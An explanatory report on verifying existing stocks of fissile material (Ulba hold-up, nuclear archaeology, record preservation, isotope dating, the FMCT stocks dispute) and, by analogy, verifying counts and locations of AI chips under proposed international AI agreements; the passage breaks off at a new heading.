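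The report would still have had to cover the uranium that remained at Ulba, including the hold-up, which is material stuck in the plant's equipment. The IAEA officials concede that in the past neither the plant nor the agency knew accurately how much hold-up there was. They consider it a minor concern, but an operator who overstates the amount can remove the difference. If a plant has 50 kg in its pipes and declares 100 kg, the operator can remove another 50 kg without creating a discrepancy in the material balance.

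Independent evaluations by Japan and Sweden identified weaknesses in the accounting, and an international programme to improve it began in June 2003. Japan paid for an instrument that measures uranium inside equipment without opening it. Plant staff took several hundred measurements before and during the stocktaking of September 2004, and inspectors repeated some of them with their own instrument. The plant then made its first effective declaration of hold-up, about nine years after safeguards began.

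### What this implies for a Russian declaration

Russia inherited most of the Soviet material, and estimates of it have changed considerably. The National Security Archive (2014) reports that in 1993 Russia's minister of atomic energy revealed a stock of up to 1,200 tonnes of HEU, far more than American analysts had thought. In the late 1990s the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A US NGO Perspective on US–Russian MPC&A Cooperation* gave 1,200 to 1,300 tonnes of HEU and 165 to 200 tonnes of plutonium for the whole former Soviet Union. The 35-tonne difference between the low and high plutonium figures is more than 4,000 significant quantities.

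Estimates of total production are too imprecise to reveal a store as small as Ulba's. The margin of error in Podvig's (2011) reconstruction of Soviet HEU production is two hundred times the amount at Ulba.

A Russian declaration compiled from the ministry's central records could therefore be wrong by hundreds of kilograms even if everyone involved were honest. It would be better for all sites to count and measure their own stock on the same day, before seeing the ministry's figures. Inspectors could then look into the differences. Plants would need some assurance that they wouldn't be punished for reporting a surplus, because otherwise their managers would have good reason to hide it.

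Inspectors would also have to expect later corrections, as in South Africa. But tolerance for honest mistakes would help a dishonest state. If inspectors found a hidden store, officials could claim that they had forgotten it, and after Ulba that would be hard to disprove. The number and size of such discoveries could help inspectors judge the claim, since real lapses should leave surpluses and shortages at many sites, including ones with no military value.

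The plutonium used in tests would be the hardest entry to check. Russia would have to declare how much it left at Semipalatinsk and in which experiments, and probably only Russia has detailed records. Ilkaev's remark about Maralinga suggests another reason for Russia to keep the figure low, since admitting to more plutonium in Kazakhstan could mean paying for more of the clean-up.

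## Closed production reactors: what evidence is lost as decades pass

If Russia ever publishes an account of its military plutonium, inspectors could check much of it against the reactors that made the plutonium. Wood and colleagues modelled a Russia that gets rid of all its weapons plutonium by 2050. If inspectors had only today's estimates of past production, the date the stock reached zero would be uncertain by more than a decade. Sampling the graphite of every production reactor would reduce that uncertainty to about three years. Inspectors can take those samples decades from now if the graphite is still there.

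### What remains of the reactors

The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* describes how far each of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had gone in dismantling its reactors. Most of the dates in the table come from Wood and colleagues.

| Country | Production reactors | Production ended | State of the cores around 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nine with graphite at Hanford, five with heavy water at Savannah River | Late 1980s | Plans to dismantle eight of the nine at Hanford, with several cores already encased; decommissioning begun at Savannah River |
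| Russia | 13 at Mayak, Seversk and Zheleznogorsk | 2010 | Not decommissioned, though some may be encased in concrete |
| Britain | Calder Hall and others | 2003 at Calder Hall | Decommissioning begun, graphite probably in place |
| France | The G-series and others | 1992 | Decommissioning begun, graphite probably in place |
| China | Jiuquan and others | About 1990, never officially confirmed | Not decommissioned |

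The cores of closed production reactors in Britain and France are probably still in place, because decommissioning can go on for years before anyone touches the core. Neutrons make the core radioactive, so operators have good reason to leave it until the shorter-lived isotopes have decayed. The International Panel on Fissile Materials pointed this out in its 2009 report, which also mentions concrete around several American and former Soviet reactors.

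Sealing a reactor in concrete preserves its graphite but makes the graphite more expensive to reach. When Wood and colleagues wrote, Hanford's KE reactor was due to be sealed in about a year, and PNNL was discussing a demonstration there with the Department of Energy. The demonstration doesn't seem to have happened, since the later exercises listed in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* (Göttsche, 2023) were elsewhere. According to the panel, nobody published quantitative results from the earlier tests on graphite from Hanford and Seversk.

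Past production is harder to verify at Savannah River, because its reactors have no graphite and made tritium as well as plutonium. In France and China, inspectors could estimate total plutonium production from the graphite, but they would have no declared figure to compare it with. France invited international observers to see that its military plants had stopped and were being dismantled. That is good evidence that production has ended, but dismantling a reactor core destroys the best evidence of how much it produced.

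Losing the core matters far more for some reactors than for others. Wood and colleagues list 19,460 kg of plutonium for the ADE-4 reactor at Seversk and 53 kg for OK-180 at Mayak. They expect graphite sampling to give ADE-4's output to within about 630 kg, including reprocessing losses. If the core were gone and the estimate from records had a 6 per cent error, the figure they give for Russia as a whole, the margin would be nearly 1,200 kg, which is wider by about 67 significant quantities. For OK-180, a 6 per cent error is only 3 kg.

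### Paper, files and people

*Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology* (Reistad, Glaser and colleagues, 2022) examined the surviving records of JEEP II, a 2-megawatt research reactor at Kjeller in Norway that ran from 1966 to 2018. No regulation specifies how long an operator must keep such records. The handwritten logbooks, with readings at least once an hour, had survived. Instruments also drew continuous curves on paper rolls, using about 700 metres of paper in a typical year. Only about 75 rolls remained, from 2008 to 2013, on shelves labelled "discard after 5 years". If earlier years were similar, the staff threw away nearly 30 km of paper. The ink on the surviving rolls had faded.

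The paper rolls are useful because they are independent of the other files. For one Saturday in February 2010, the team compared the rise in water temperature across the core, recorded on a roll, with the current in radiation detectors, stored in a digital file. Together the two records showed that the reactor had shut down six times and produced 67.1 per cent of its maximum output that day. A forger would have had to change both in the same way. If the roll is lost, there is one fewer record to check the others against.

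Digital files take less space but need constant upkeep, and Fetter warned in 1993 that a state could alter them without detection. Paper gives forensic examiners more evidence. For example, writing on one sheet leaves impressions on the sheets beneath, which can show the order in which somebody filled in a logbook. Examiners can detect these impressions up to seven sheets down in documents up to 60 years old. In 2026, that excludes documents written before 1966, including those from Hanford's first two decades of operation. A scan would preserve the numbers but not the impressions or the ink, so Reistad and colleagues want archives to keep the originals as well.

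Surviving records can still be hard to use. Britain's 2006 review of its HEU found entries that lacked units or an enrichment value, and some that did not distinguish new HEU from recycled HEU. Where units are missing, a reviewer may have to judge whether a quantity is in grams or kilograms.

The people who could settle such questions are retiring or dying. An engineer who was 30 when the last American production reactors closed is now nearly 70. The team at Kjeller relied on a staff member with long experience of running the reactor, and said some entries would have been difficult to interpret without that person.

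The American records may be in better condition than most. Reistad and colleagues mention reports that the operating records of many, perhaps all, of the US plutonium production reactors still exist.

### Waste, tails and buildings

Reprocessing waste stays measurable until final disposal. By 2010 the United States had buried waste containing about 3 tonnes of plutonium in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a deep repository in New Mexico. The International Panel on Fissile Materials thought reopening those chambers might be impractical. An error made before disposal is therefore likely to stay in the accounts. Such errors can be large. Göttsche cites one waste crib at Hanford that may have held 150 kg of plutonium, compared with an earlier estimate of 27 kg.

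Mixing waste from different reprocessing campaigns complicates the analysis even while the tanks are accessible. Göttsche describes a hypothetical state that declares one campaign from ten years ago and hides another from thirty years ago, which produced weapon-grade plutonium. The waste from both is in one tank, and 40 per cent of it comes from the declared campaign. Using five isotopes, each measured to within 5 per cent, a computer recovers the burn-up and age of both batches. If it starts from the declared figures for the declared campaign, the uncertainty about the hidden one falls by roughly 30 to 50 per cent.

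This is a better result than Jung and colleagues got for mixtures of lightly irradiated fuel, probably because Göttsche's program was given the reactor design and set to find exactly two campaigns. Real tanks may hold waste from dozens of campaigns. Turning the waste into glass for disposal also tends to average out differences between batches that inspectors might otherwise have sampled separately.

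Operators have already re-enriched, blended or chemically converted many of the American tails. Moving the cylinders also makes it harder to tell where they were filled. In 2001 more than 6,000 of them stood beside the closed K-25 plant at Oak Ridge, and from 2002 the United States shipped them to another enrichment site at Portsmouth, Ohio. The move did not change the isotopes in the tails, but an inspector now needs labels and shipping papers to know which plant filled the cylinders.

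Enrichment buildings can be less informative than one would expect, even before anyone clears them. In the mid-1990s, American experts took samples at the Portsmouth and Paducah plants to see what foreign inspectors could learn. They analysed five of the samples in full and found no HEU in any, although three came from Portsmouth, which had made uranium enriched to as much as 97 per cent until 1992. Finding no HEU in an old plant is therefore weak evidence that it never made any. The samples did contain traces of weapon-grade plutonium, which had arrived with uranium recovered from reactor fuel.

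### A clock that runs down

Some evidence weakens even if nobody touches it. Inspectors dated North Korea's plutonium by its plutonium-241, which halves every 14.3 years. To distinguish two campaigns a year apart, a laboratory has to detect how much the remaining share changes in a year:

| Years since separation | Plutonium-241 left | Change over the next year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
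| 2 | 90.8% | 4.3 |
| 20 | 37.9% | 1.8 |
| 60 | 5.5% | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.8% | 0.04 |

Suppose contamination and instrument noise hide any change smaller than 0.5 per cent of the original amount. Two years after separation, the laboratory can easily tell the campaigns apart. After 60 years it can't, unless they were about two years apart, and after 100 years the noise is nearly as large as what is left of the isotope. (If the error shrank along with the remaining plutonium-241, the clock would work for longer.)

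Göttsche's waste method would also lose evidence as the waste ages. One of the five isotopes it uses, europium-154, has a half-life of about 8.6 years, so less than 1 per cent of it is left after 60 years. Two of the others, molybdenum-95 and neodymium-142, are stable. The burn-up of very old waste should therefore be easier to determine than its date.

### Evidence that lasts or improves

Fetter's original 1993 proposal for reactors was to measure long-lived radioactive isotopes that neutrons create in the core. He required a half-life of at least 100 years, so that the result would not depend on when the reactor ran. Calcium-41 easily meets this condition. Its half-life is 103,000 years, so 99.96 per cent of it remains after 60 years. Nickel-63 has a half-life of only 100 years, so a third of it is gone after 60. An inspector would have to correct for this decay using the reactor's operating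 dates, which probably come from the state under inspection.

The isotope ratios that PNNL measures in graphite don't have this problem, and Wood and colleagues call this signal permanent. A core also becomes less dangerous to work in as its short-lived isotopes decay, so waiting helps a little.

Outside knowledge can also improve over time. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reports that technical articles and memoirs have considerably reduced the uncertainty about Russia's stocks. For China, earlier estimates of plutonium production ranged from 2.1 to 6.6 tonnes, while a newer one cited by Wood and colleagues is 2 ± 0.5 tonnes. The panel attributes the improvement to newly released official information on the early programme, media reports and memoirs. But governments choose what they release, and an author who misremembers a reactor's power in 1970 may have no surviving colleague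 to correct the mistake.

### Proposals to preserve the evidence

The simplest proposal is to delay dismantlement and disposal. In 2010 the panel asked states to keep the key parts of their production reactors intact until international teams could sample them, and to keep tails and any waste containing plutonium and HEU until outsiders had checked them. Each weapon state could begin by offering one reactor as a test site. In the early 2020s Göttsche expected the methods to need at least another decade of development, so inspectors might learn much more from a core if it is dismantled later.

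The objection to keeping a core, a tank or a field of cylinders is the cost of guarding and maintaining it when no treaty that would use it is in sight. Clean-up programmes are also meant to remove these things.

Taking the samples now and storing them would be cheaper. For North Korea, the panel accepted in its 2009 report that significant samples from known locations in the core could serve in place of the core itself. The 90 samples that provided the evidence for Trawsfynydd's 3.6 tonnes of plutonium had a total volume of less than 20 cubic centimetres. But a state that drilled its own samples could take them from a less heavily used part of the core, or from another reactor. Outsiders would have to watch the drilling and seal the containers, which requires access that states are reluctant to give.

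They have some reason to be reluctant. American experts could tell from the traces at Portsmouth and Paducah what kind of reactor had made the plutonium and which chemical process had probably separated it. The panel says the United States apparently considered this information very sensitive.

Records raise fewer practical difficulties. *Preserving the Record* (Glaser, 2021) proposed a framework for preserving the history of nuclear facilities, and the work at Kjeller was a first trial. The trial included a way to make later changes to a record detectable without disclosing its contents. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string. Reistad and colleagues published the string for a week of JEEP II's detector readings, so anyone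 who receives that file in 2050 can check that it has not changed since 2021.

A state could use the same technique for a secret declaration, publishing the string now and the text when a treaty required it. If the declaration were very short, such as a plutonium total to the nearest tenth of a tonne, a computer could try every plausible figure in under a second and find the one that matched. The state could prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

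The larger weakness is that a hash proves only that a file has not changed since the state published the hash, and the file may already have been false. The state can also say later that it has lost the file. Reistad and colleagues wonder why anyone would bother to forge operating records when it is so easy to claim that they no longer exist. A published hash makes that claim more awkward but can't disprove it. Files hashed early would also contain honest mistakes, like the 70 kg or so of HEU that South Africa added to its total, so states would need a way to publish dated corrections.

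For states worried about secrecy, Göttsche suggests that inspectors start with one or two years of records from a single facility and take no measurements. This would tell them little about the total stock.

No weapon state seems to have adopted any of these proposals as policy. In 2022 Reistad and colleagues knew of no systematic effort to preserve the records of nuclear facilities to the standard verification would need. Göttsche found no declaration of fissile material that mentions using nuclear archaeology. The United States held a joint verification exercise with Canada in 2021, and another with Britain in 2022 that involved cutting graphite samples from a closed reactor of the Trawsfynydd type. These exercises gave inspectors practice but did not commit anyone to keep a production reactor intact.

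The United States also offered to let the IAEA verify the plutonium going into the New Mexico repository, but the agency did not accept. According to Augusta CEO's *Preserving the History of the Savannah River Site* (2020), a programme at the site has compiled an inventory and historical description of its Cold War facilities since 1997, and a curator looks after objects from them. The programme is intended to preserve heritage and works with the site's museum.

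## The proposed fissile material cutoff treaty: whether to count existing stocks

No treaty requires the nuclear-armed states to preserve evidence of their past production. The closest proposal is a fissile material cutoff treaty (FMCT), which would ban making plutonium and HEU for nuclear weapons. Governments have discussed it for decades without negotiating a text, largely because they disagree about whether it should cover material made before it enters into force. NTI's *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)* explains that those who want to include that material tend to omit "cutoff" from the treaty's name.

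The dispute is mostly about fairness between rivals, but both sides also make a technical argument. Some supporters of including existing stocks say inspectors need to know their total as a baseline for checking that production has ended. Opponents reply that nobody could verify that total.

### The Shannon mandate

In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a ban that would be "internationally and effectively verifiable". Negotiations were to take place at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. The conference asked Gerald Shannon, Canada's ambassador, to find terms on which talks could start.

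*Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations* (Shannon, 1995) set out a mandate for a committee to negotiate a ban on "the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons". Some delegations thought this covered only future production. Others thought it allowed the committee to consider past production too, and others wanted to discuss how states manage fissile material. Shannon won agreement by adding that the mandate did not stop any delegation from raising these issues later.

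This allowed everyone to accept the mandate without giving up a position. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, supporters of a narrow mandate wanted a first step that would cap the military production of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and bring some verification to India, Israel and Pakistan. The institute also reports that the conference agreed in August 1998 to set up a negotiating committee. The conference adopted a mandate again on 29 May 2009, according to *A Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty*, published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Neither decision led to substantive negotiations.

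### The case for banning only future production

The UN General Assembly's *Group of Governmental Experts to make recommendations on possible aspects* (2015) is the most detailed record of the arguments. The experts came from 25 states, including the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and India, and adopted the report unanimously by setting out their disagreements instead of resolving them.

Experts who wanted to leave stocks out argued that the mandate did not cover them, or that including them would reduce support for the treaty. Some also doubted that states could account accurately for decades of production. They feared that declarations nobody could verify would lead to unfounded accusations of cheating.

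States have reason to fear being bound by a declared baseline. If the United States had been bound by one that left out the 0.4 tonnes of plutonium workers later recovered at Rocky Flats and Hanford, a rival could have called that plutonium new production.

France supports a ban on future production and published a full text, *French draft for a Treaty Banning the Production of Fissile Material* (2015). France argues that ending production would limit the size of arsenals. For the largest holders, this limit would be very high. The United States held 95.4 tonnes of plutonium in 2009, nearly 12,000 significant quantities, though not all of it is suitable or available for weapons.

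### Pakistan's objection

Pakistan has been the most outspoken opponent of starting talks on the Shannon mandate. It argues in its *Elements of a Fissile Material Treaty (FMT)* (2015) that the treaty's keenest supporters have already stockpiled "thousands of tons" of weapons-grade material and stopped producing more, so a ban only on future production would require no sacrifice from them. The tonnage looks too high, since the world's stock of unirradiated HEU is about 1,240 tonnes, but the argument doesn't depend on that figure.

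Pakistan's main concern is India. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014) quotes Ambassador Zamir Akram, who objected to a treaty that ignored "the asymmetry of stocks in our region". He added that the United States and other suppliers had worsened the asymmetry by lifting nuclear trade restrictions on India but not on Pakistan.

Suppose, hypothetically, that one rival has 1,000 kg and the other 400 kg, and each makes 50 kg a year. A ban today would fix the ratio at 2.5 to 1. After ten more years of production, the stocks would be 1,500 and 900 kg, a ratio of 1.7 to 1, so the weaker side has a reason to wait. But if the stronger side can make 100 kg a year, the stocks after ten years would be 2,000 and 900 kg, and the gap would have grown from 600 to 1,100 kg. Pakistan's complaint about trade therefore partly weakens its own position, because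 a ban would also stop India from using its advantage to produce more.

Declaring the stocks would not change the ratio either. Pakistan wants "mutual and balanced reductions" of material that is not yet in weapons. This is a demand for disarmament, and a declared baseline would only be a step towards it.

### Proposals in between

France and Pakistan are closer on some kinds of material than their dispute suggests:

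| Material made before the treaty | France's draft | Pakistan's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| In warheads or stored warhead parts | Outside the treaty | Left for a later convention on nuclear weapons |
| Set aside for weapons or held in reserve | Outside the treaty | Balanced reductions, regional or global |
| From retired warheads | Outside, unless the state declares it surplus | Inspectors check that it does not return to weapons |
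| Declared surplus to military needs | Voluntary declaration, then verification | Verification |
| Naval fuel | Not clearly covered | Verification |
| Civilian | Compulsory declaration and verification | Verification |

The civilian entry closes an obvious loophole. Without it, a state could move tonnes of existing civilian plutonium into weapons without producing a gram.

Pakistan also wants the nuclear-weapon states to give a "full verifiable accounting" of material that is unaccounted for. The United States could not provide one for its 2.4 tonnes of missing plutonium, though it could publish the evidence for its explanations.

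Some of the 2015 experts suggested handling reductions through a separate protocol, a parallel agreement or voluntary steps, possibly with a deadline. This would let talks on production begin, but Pakistan would have to stop its production in return for a promise about India's stock. Other experts doubted that such arrangements could be verified. A few also warned that strict rules for surplus material would discourage states from declaring any.

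### Could new plutonium pass for old?

Inspectors can verify much of a production ban without knowing how much material a state made in the past. If the state closes a reprocessing plant, they can seal the equipment and watch for any restart. If the plant keeps running for civilian purposes, they can measure what it makes from the treaty's first day. They must also know what is in the plant on that day, but not what it made in earlier years.

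Under a treaty that covers only future production, secret production outside monitored plants would be difficult to detect. Suppose such a treaty enters into force in January 2030, and a state with an undeclared military stock secretly separates 20 kg of plutonium in 2033. Once the plutonium is in the military store, it is part of a stock whose size inspectors don't know.

Suppose also that inspectors obtain a plutonium sample in 2035 and the state says the plutonium is old. If americium dating, which was used in North Korea, gives a date of 2033, that would be suspicious but wouldn't prove new production, because the state may only have purified old plutonium again.

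Purification cannot reset the decay of the plutonium-241 itself. If inspectors can estimate its original share from the other isotopes and the type of reactor, they can estimate when the fuel was irradiated. In 2035 the possible histories would look like this:

| History | Americium date | Plutonium-241 left since irradiation | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irradiated and separated in 1985, then left alone | 1985 | 9% | Yes |
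| Irradiated and separated in 1985, purified again in 2033 | 2033 | 9% | Yes |
| Irradiated in 1985, stored as spent fuel, separated in 2033 | 2033 | 9% | No |
| Irradiated in 2032, separated in 2033 | 2033 | 86% | No |

Dating would expose plutonium from fuel irradiated after the treaty if nobody had mixed it with older plutonium. If 2 kg of it were mixed with 18 kg from 1985, about 17 per cent of the batch's original plutonium-241 would remain, and the whole batch would appear to date from about 1998.

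Analysing a plutonium sample cannot distinguish purified old plutonium from plutonium newly separated from old fuel. The French draft treaty defines plutonium production as separation from fuel, so separating plutonium from old fuel would break the ban but purifying old plutonium would not. Inspectors would therefore have to find the secret plant or notice that spent fuel was missing. To notice missing fuel, they would need a baseline inventory of spent fuel, which is made up of countable assemblies and is much easier to check than a stock of weapons plutonium.

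HEU is even harder to date because the proportions of its main isotopes hardly change over a few decades. Even uranium-234 has a half-life of about 246,000 years. Only the decay products give a date, and purification removes them. HEU enriched in 1985 and purified in 2033 would therefore look the same age as HEU enriched in 2033.

An old date is better evidence than a recent one. If every decay product in a sample points to 1985, the material almost certainly existed before 2030, because making newer material look that old would require adding several decay products in the right proportions. Dating can therefore often support an honest state's account, but it rarely proves that a state has cheated.

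Dating would also be of limited use for traces at old plants. Some of the 2015 experts questioned environmental sampling in states with large past programmes, because residues could cause false alarms. An HEU particle one micrometre across contains about 13 billion uranium atoms. Its uranium-234 produces only about 360 atoms of thorium-230 a year, and instruments detect a small fraction of them. A particle ten times as wide contains a thousand times as many atoms and would be much easier to date.

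### What a baseline would add

If the state had declared 500 kg of plutonium in 2030, and inspectors had measured it, they would not need to date the plutonium they found in 2035. Anything beyond 500 kg would violate either the production ban, if it was new, or the duty to declare, if it was old.

For verifying a ban on new production, a correct baseline matters more than a complete one. A state that planned to produce secretly would gain by declaring too much. It could declare 600 kg, hold 500, and later make 100 kg to fill the gap. Inspectors could prevent this by measuring the stock in 2030, without reconstructing how the state had produced it. A state that declared too little would keep a hidden reserve, as many suspected North Korea of doing, but the reserve would not be new production.

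Inspectors need to reconstruct past production to find a hidden reserve, but not to measure a declared stock, so the opponents' argument about lost records is weaker than it first appears.

Access is the more serious obstacle. Some of the 2015 experts said that inspectors could not distinguish material in weapons from other material in classified form, and that security commitments ruled out effective verification. Pakistan's proposal would also exclude warheads. If 300 of the 500 kg were in uncounted warheads, the state could put its 20 kg of new plutonium into more warheads, and inspectors would still find the declared 200 kg. The proposal would limit reserves, but it would not give inspectors the total that the technical argument requires.

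A baseline count of existing stocks would help, but the experts who call it indispensable seem to overstate its value. With or without one, inspectors would mainly depend on finding any secret plant, unless the state agreed to have all its material measured, including the material in its weapons. No nuclear-armed state has offered that.

### How the drafts would verify a ban

The American draft of May 2006 had no verification provisions. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it would have banned new production for 15 years and needed only the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to enter into force.

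The International Panel on Fissile Materials wrote an alternative draft, which Canada, Japan and the Netherlands sent to the conference in September 2009. The panel would rely on the IAEA for verification, and it expects the duties of nuclear-weapon states to overlap strongly with those that other states already have under the NPT. It concedes that the agency's safeguards division would have to grow substantially, though at a tiny cost compared with weapons programmes (*IPFM draft FM(C)T with article-by-article explanation*, 2009).

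France's draft treaty would create a small new organisation to work with the IAEA. Each state would have 60 days to declare its enrichment and reprocessing plants, including closed and dismantled ones, if their capacity exceeded a threshold that the draft leaves blank. Based on the South African figures, making one significant quantity of HEU from natural uranium takes about 4,400 units of separative work. A plant with a capacity of half that per year would need only two years, so the threshold would have to be well below 4,400 units a year, or inspectors would need other ways to monitor small plants.

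If a state could not dispel a suspicion, the head of the organisation France proposed could order a challenge inspection, which the executive council could stop only by a three-quarters majority. If another state explicitly requested an inspection, the head could refuse only by showing that the request was abusive or frivolous. These rules would make an inspection harder to block politically than the one the IAEA requested in North Korea in 1993, but a government could still refuse to let inspectors in.

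The 2015 experts could not agree on which facilities to inspect. A "focused" approach would concentrate on enrichment and reprocessing plants and the places that handle what they produce. A "comprehensive" approach would cover most of the fuel cycle, including power reactors and spent fuel. Pakistan prefers the comprehensive approach and dismisses objections about cost and technology as pretexts. It has a good argument about spent fuel, because the focused approach would not routinely count the fuel from which a state could secretly separate plutonium. But wider inspections would cost more, and some experts thought the risk too small to justify them.

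Most of the experts supported challenge inspections or something similar. They disagreed about whether the IAEA or a new body should do the work, and a few wanted checks only on declared production.

Another group of 25 states agreed a report on 8 June 2018. Its chair, Heidi Hulan of Canada, said in Arms Control Today's *Fissile Material Report Points Toward Treaty* that the report narrowed the possible provisions so far that little remained except to negotiate. She endorsed a description of it as "two inches from a negotiating text". Meyer (2018), in *UN high-level fissile material cut-off treaty expert preparatory group report*, saw little prospect of progress. Pakistan, the state that objected most, had stayed out of both groups and called the earlier one "ill-advised", so the report could not settle the question of stocks for that country.

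### The talks in 2026

The Conference on Disarmament has still not begun negotiating the treaty. In its 2022 decision on its work, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the conference acknowledged a "longstanding impasse". In December 2023 the General Assembly again urged it to start, and asked states with weapons material to be more open about that material. UNIDIR's *Taking Stock of the Fissile Material Cut off Treaty Process* (2024) sets out options for dealing with existing stocks but describes the prospects for talks as uncertain.

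Supporters have continued to promote the proposal elsewhere. In 2025 eighteen states and the European Union submitted the paper *Towards a treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons* (United Nations) to a preparatory meeting for the NPT review, and ministers from the Friends of FMCT group met in New York that September. But the review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document (Flatoff and Kimball 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

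China's position has also become a bigger issue. According to CISS (2026), a Pakistani think tank, the American representative in Geneva said China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states without a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons. If China is enlarging its stock, it has a reason similar to Pakistan's for delaying a ban, however the treaty treats existing stocks.

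## AI chips: establishing how many exist and where

Proposed agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) raise the question of whether to count existing computer chips, just as a cutoff treaty does for existing fissile material. Companies train advanced AI models on AI accelerators, processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Analysts count these chips in units of the best-known one, the H100, sold by the American company Nvidia. A chip that calculates twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

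Many of the proposals would limit the computation used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. To enforce such a limit, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Monitoring factories would cover new chips, but chips sold earlier, in 2024 for example, would still work. Inspectors would therefore need a baseline of the chips that existed when the agreement began.

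*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks, much as nuclear inspectors do. One is to check that declared computing follows the rules. The other is to show that nobody is hiding data centres or large, scattered collections of chips, which is the completeness problem again.

### What the proposals would have states declare

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects AI far more capable than humans to threaten human extinction. Their treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit some models had already exceeded by 2025, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

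The treaty would require any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would submit a register of these chips with their location, type, quantity and connections, and their serial numbers where available. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making chips.

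The limit of 16 is based on how long training would take. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their top speed would need 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² calculations and two years to reach the banned amount of 10²⁴. An owner of that many undeclared chips could therefore pass the monitoring threshold, but reaching the banned amount would be impractical.

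*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this draft with seven other proposals. Three of those also set numerical limits: Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, all from 2025. The table shows their limits on computing speed, converted to H100-equivalents.

| Proposal | Training ban (calculations) | Chips monitored or licensed above (H100-equivalents) | Register of chip locations | Methods for finding hidden chips |
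|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 16 | Yes | Satellites, aircraft, power use, whistleblowers, interviews |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | About 100 | Yes | Satellites, aircraft, power use |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | About 1,000 | Yes | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Not specified | No | None |

Al Ramiah et al. would instead track and cap the production of new chips. The other four proposals (Wasil et al., Harack et al., Baker et al., and Scher, Thiergart et al.) describe verification methods without specifying the limits. All four include a register of locations and a way to look for hidden chips.

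*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to keep a register of AI chips accurate. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Alternatively, each chip could prove roughly where it is by responding to signals from servers around the world. A chip that responds within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of the server, because light travels 300 km per millisecond and the signal has to go both ways. But each chip would sign its responses with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could have another computer respond from the declared site.

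For undeclared chips, Scher and Thiergart would rather trace the supply chain than search for covert data centres. They expect these to be hard to find and note that developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

Scher and colleagues combine both approaches. Their plan would use sales records, satellite images, electricity data, interviews, whistleblowers and black-market monitoring. Inspectors would start with sites of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, reach those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and spend up to two years on the rest. But the treaty text requires a complete register after 120 days, so the first registers would probably be incomplete even if every state were honest.

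If a state's register looked false, other states could request a challenge inspection. Under the draft, an executive council would have to approve the inspection. The council would at first consist of only the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Under France's draft fissile material treaty, by contrast, stopping an inspection would require a three-quarters majority.

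### Finding a data centre that nobody declared

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar limit and explain it mainly by cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and must remove the same amount of heat. It typically needs large chillers or rows of cooling towers, which look odd beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100s, the operator can use the kind of air-cooled chillers found on hospitals and hotels. At 100, the whole installation fits into a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

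A program by Joshua Clymer identifies data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four.

Electricity records also can't reliably identify data centres. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out to a power company, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting all aluminium smelters to check that none has been converted into a data centre. Smaller sites are harder to spot, because a site with 100 H100s draws about as much power as a mid-sized commercial customer, and there are millions of those.

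These limits apply only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

Whether small hidden sites could defeat an agreement depends on its training limit. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ calculations in 12 days, so a site too small to find reliably could break their ban within two weeks. Miotti and Aguirre propose a limit of 10²⁷, which even 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach. Satellites are therefore much better suited to verifying the higher limit. Scher and colleagues chose the lower one because they think models near the higher limit could already be dangerous, and because better algorithms keep increasing what a given amount of calculation can achieve.

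### How many AI chips exist

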